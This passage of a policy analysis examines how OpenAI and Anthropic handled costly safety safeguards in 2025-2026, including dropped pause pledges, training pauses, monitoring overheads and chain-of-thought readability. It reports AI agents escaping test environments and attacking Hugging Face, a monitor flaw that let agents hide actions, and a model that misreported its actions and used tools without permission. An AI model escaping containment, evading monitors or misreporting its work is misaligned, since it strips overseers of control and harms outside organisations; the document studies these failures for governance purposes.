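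Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their warning of a race to the bottom assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever is first. They also note that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI advances gradually, a firm that is three months late loses some sales for three months. But if one system suddenly puts its owner years ahead, the owner may no longer depend on customers' good opinion, and a fine may come too late to matter. Askell and colleagues accept that market forces and liability would then do little for safety, which would have to come from rules that apply before deployment.

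Epoch's estimate that open models trail by four months favours the gradual view for now, because it suggests that others soon reproduce most of what a leader can do. But the estimate doesn't settle what happens once AI systems do most of the research. In Gan's model, the labs take about 15 of the 18 months to cover the first half of the distance to the final system, and only three to cover the rest. A 100% overhead at *g* = 15 also causes a delay of roughly three months. A developer with that delay might lose few customers today, but in the last stage of Gan's model it would be only halfway to the final system when its rival finished.

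## What AI developers did with costly safeguards in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted safeguards that slowed their work or made it more expensive. None of these safeguards limited an AI system to plans that a weaker checker could approve. They still offer a first test of whether competition leads developers to drop such restrictions, because a rival could save time or money by not adopting the safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it covers too few firms and too short a period to settle the question.

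| Date | Decision | Followed an incident? | Time given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds protections against weapons misuse | No | None reported |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No | None |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Yes | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than its predecessor | No | None |
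| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Yes | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, poor results in internal tests | One release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | No | At least six weeks |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards models would need as they became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

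In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It could not tell from its tests whether its models had passed the danger threshold, so it acted as if they had. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost to the company as reasonable but gives no figure. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. If Anthropic's example influenced them, competition helped to spread a safeguard.

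Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

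This is the clearest evidence for erosion, because Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for giving up the pledge. It also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it acted before any rival had forced it to choose, out of concern that keeping the pledge might hurt it later.

There were other reasons besides competition. Anthropic had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, and some safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A pledge to pause until such security existed could have stopped the company indefinitely.

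Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but may not delay. Anthropic kept the appendix containing these promises in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April.

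These promises do not cover the case in which a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a firm has most to lose by waiting and when the models of AI races predict the most danger. The promises also apply to whole AI models rather than individual plans. The policy's table of recommended safeguards includes monitoring AI behaviour and restricting what AI systems can do inside a company, but it does not require models to reason in readable text.

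*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic dropped a promise about the future, which might have made rivals more willing to hold back too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

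### Readable reasoning

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra. This is the best example of a developer choosing less readable reasoning to improve performance, and no incident forced the choice. Mint's opinion column *Caution* argues that OpenAI has started a race to build models that disclose less.

OpenAI limited its use of the technique. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called monitoring written reasoning a core goal of the company's research, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). The same article quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. He did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively, which would destroy this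 kind of monitoring.

Other safety researchers were also alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish a taboo against such techniques, and that regulation might now be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. A limited use of recurrence weakens that taboo even if it does little harm itself, because the next firm can cite Astra as a precedent.

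Reasoning may also become harder to monitor even when no developer chooses an unreadable design. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports work with OpenAI colleagues on two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how much control it has over what it writes. Better initial training and some architectural changes increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. Both signs are imperfect substitutes for measuring monitorability directly, but the team concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

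If that is right, keeping reasoning readable could eventually mean giving up some of the progress that makes models more capable, a much larger sacrifice than avoiding one architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with initial training and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing what might come after this kind of monitoring. The safeguard could therefore disappear because it stops working, even if every firm would have been willing to make that sacrifice to keep it.

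OpenAI has kept one restriction that protects readable reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought during training. A grader that could read it might penalise the model for writing that it intended to cheat, and the model could then learn to leave out the intention and cheat anyway.

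The practice is older than the incidents of 2026 and easy to apply, because the developer only has to withhold text from a program. Its main drawback is that the developer loses a chance to correct bad reasoning directly, and that loss is hard to quantify. The practice has survived so far, but it has faced less competitive pressure than a restriction that slows every answer.

### OpenAI's training pauses

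In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking also contributed to the decision. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

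OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research. One requirement is monitoring, which OpenAI estimated adds 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

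This is a 20% performance tax on the monitored work, in Leike's terms. If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's effective compute, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the developer would fall about 25 days behind. The actual delay should be shorter because much of a developer's compute goes to other work. A firm could probably sustain this overhead for a long time without losing many customers.

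The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used, which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

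OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", but did not say how large. At 15-fold annual growth, an 11-day pause is roughly equivalent to a 9% compute overhead. This assumes that all progress stopped, although researchers could still fix security problems and plan their next experiments.

Both pauses followed failures for which OpenAI was responsible. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organisations could complain, withdraw business or bring legal claims. The pauses therefore fit the argument by Askell and colleagues that firms take more care when they bear the cost of their failures, but they are weaker evidence that a firm would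 accept such a delay as a precaution.

Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was training its most advanced models without live internet access and monitoring them in most internal and external uses. The Straits Times reports that Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's earlier safeguards, including a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

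### Safety cases and a cancelled release

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's September guidelines proposed that developers make one for reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The guidelines covered data checks, containment and live monitoring, but not releasing a model or using it inside the company. The proposal was not binding, and OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

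By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. It also evaluates how monitorable a model is during training and before deployment. A poor result does not necessarily stop a release, and OpenAI had released Astra despite one.

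OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

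The decision came about a week after the second pause began, but OpenAI said it concerned a different model from those in the pause. OpenAI had found the problems in its own tests. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was left in a strong position with its latest model, Claude Opus 5.5. If so, OpenAI gave up a release when one would have helped it, although experiments on racing suggest that a firm that is behind would do the opposite.

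OpenAI lost less than an entire model when it decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and it hoped to reuse the newer model's base for further training. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. An assistant that misreports its actions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI would have had to deal with complaints if it had sold the model, just as a chip maker would if it sold a faulty chip instead of throwing it away.

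### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

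Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 15-fold annual growth, the delay equals a compute overhead of about 37%, much more than either of OpenAI's pauses if one counts only their length. Anthropic delayed voluntarily, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause under fixed conditions. A voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a pledge, since the firm can end it whenever competition intensifies.

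Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence that investors value caution, because the price may have risen for other reasons. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors immediately penalise any firm that slows down.

After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a six-week delay, Anthropic may therefore advance further in a year than it did at the earlier pace without one.

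### Asking rivals to share the cost

Both companies want rules that would make their competitors bear similar costs. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

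On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). None of these measures requires checkable plans or readable reasoning. In a November statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman said the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

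Illinois has imposed a legal requirement on AI developers, with annual audits from 2028. These audits may reveal that a developer has neglected its safeguards, but they happen too late for auditors to approve or reject each plan before an AI system carries it out.

The proposal closest to a rule about readable reasoning came from OpenAI in November. Pachocki suggested that developers measure their progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token of a text more accurately, and agree on a level that nobody may go below until monitoring has improved enough. His example of a sufficient improvement was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI later added that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

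If all competitors accepted such a limit, none could gain an advantage by ignoring monitorability. The limit might not keep reasoning readable, because a new way of inspecting a model's internal activity could satisfy the condition. Perplexity is also an awkward measure to enforce. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that companies test their models on different data and that perplexity misses the large gains from written reasoning.

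OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to start the process, a real concession because competitors can see from them how far it has got. The limit remains a proposal, however. OpenAI wrote that shared standards are essential for progress to continue without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

Amodei's November essay proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of his earlier essay feared tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the rules. A large firm can spread the cost of an audit over far more customers than a small one, so supporting common rules is not necessarily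 a sacrifice for it.

Anthropic wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The company has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days.
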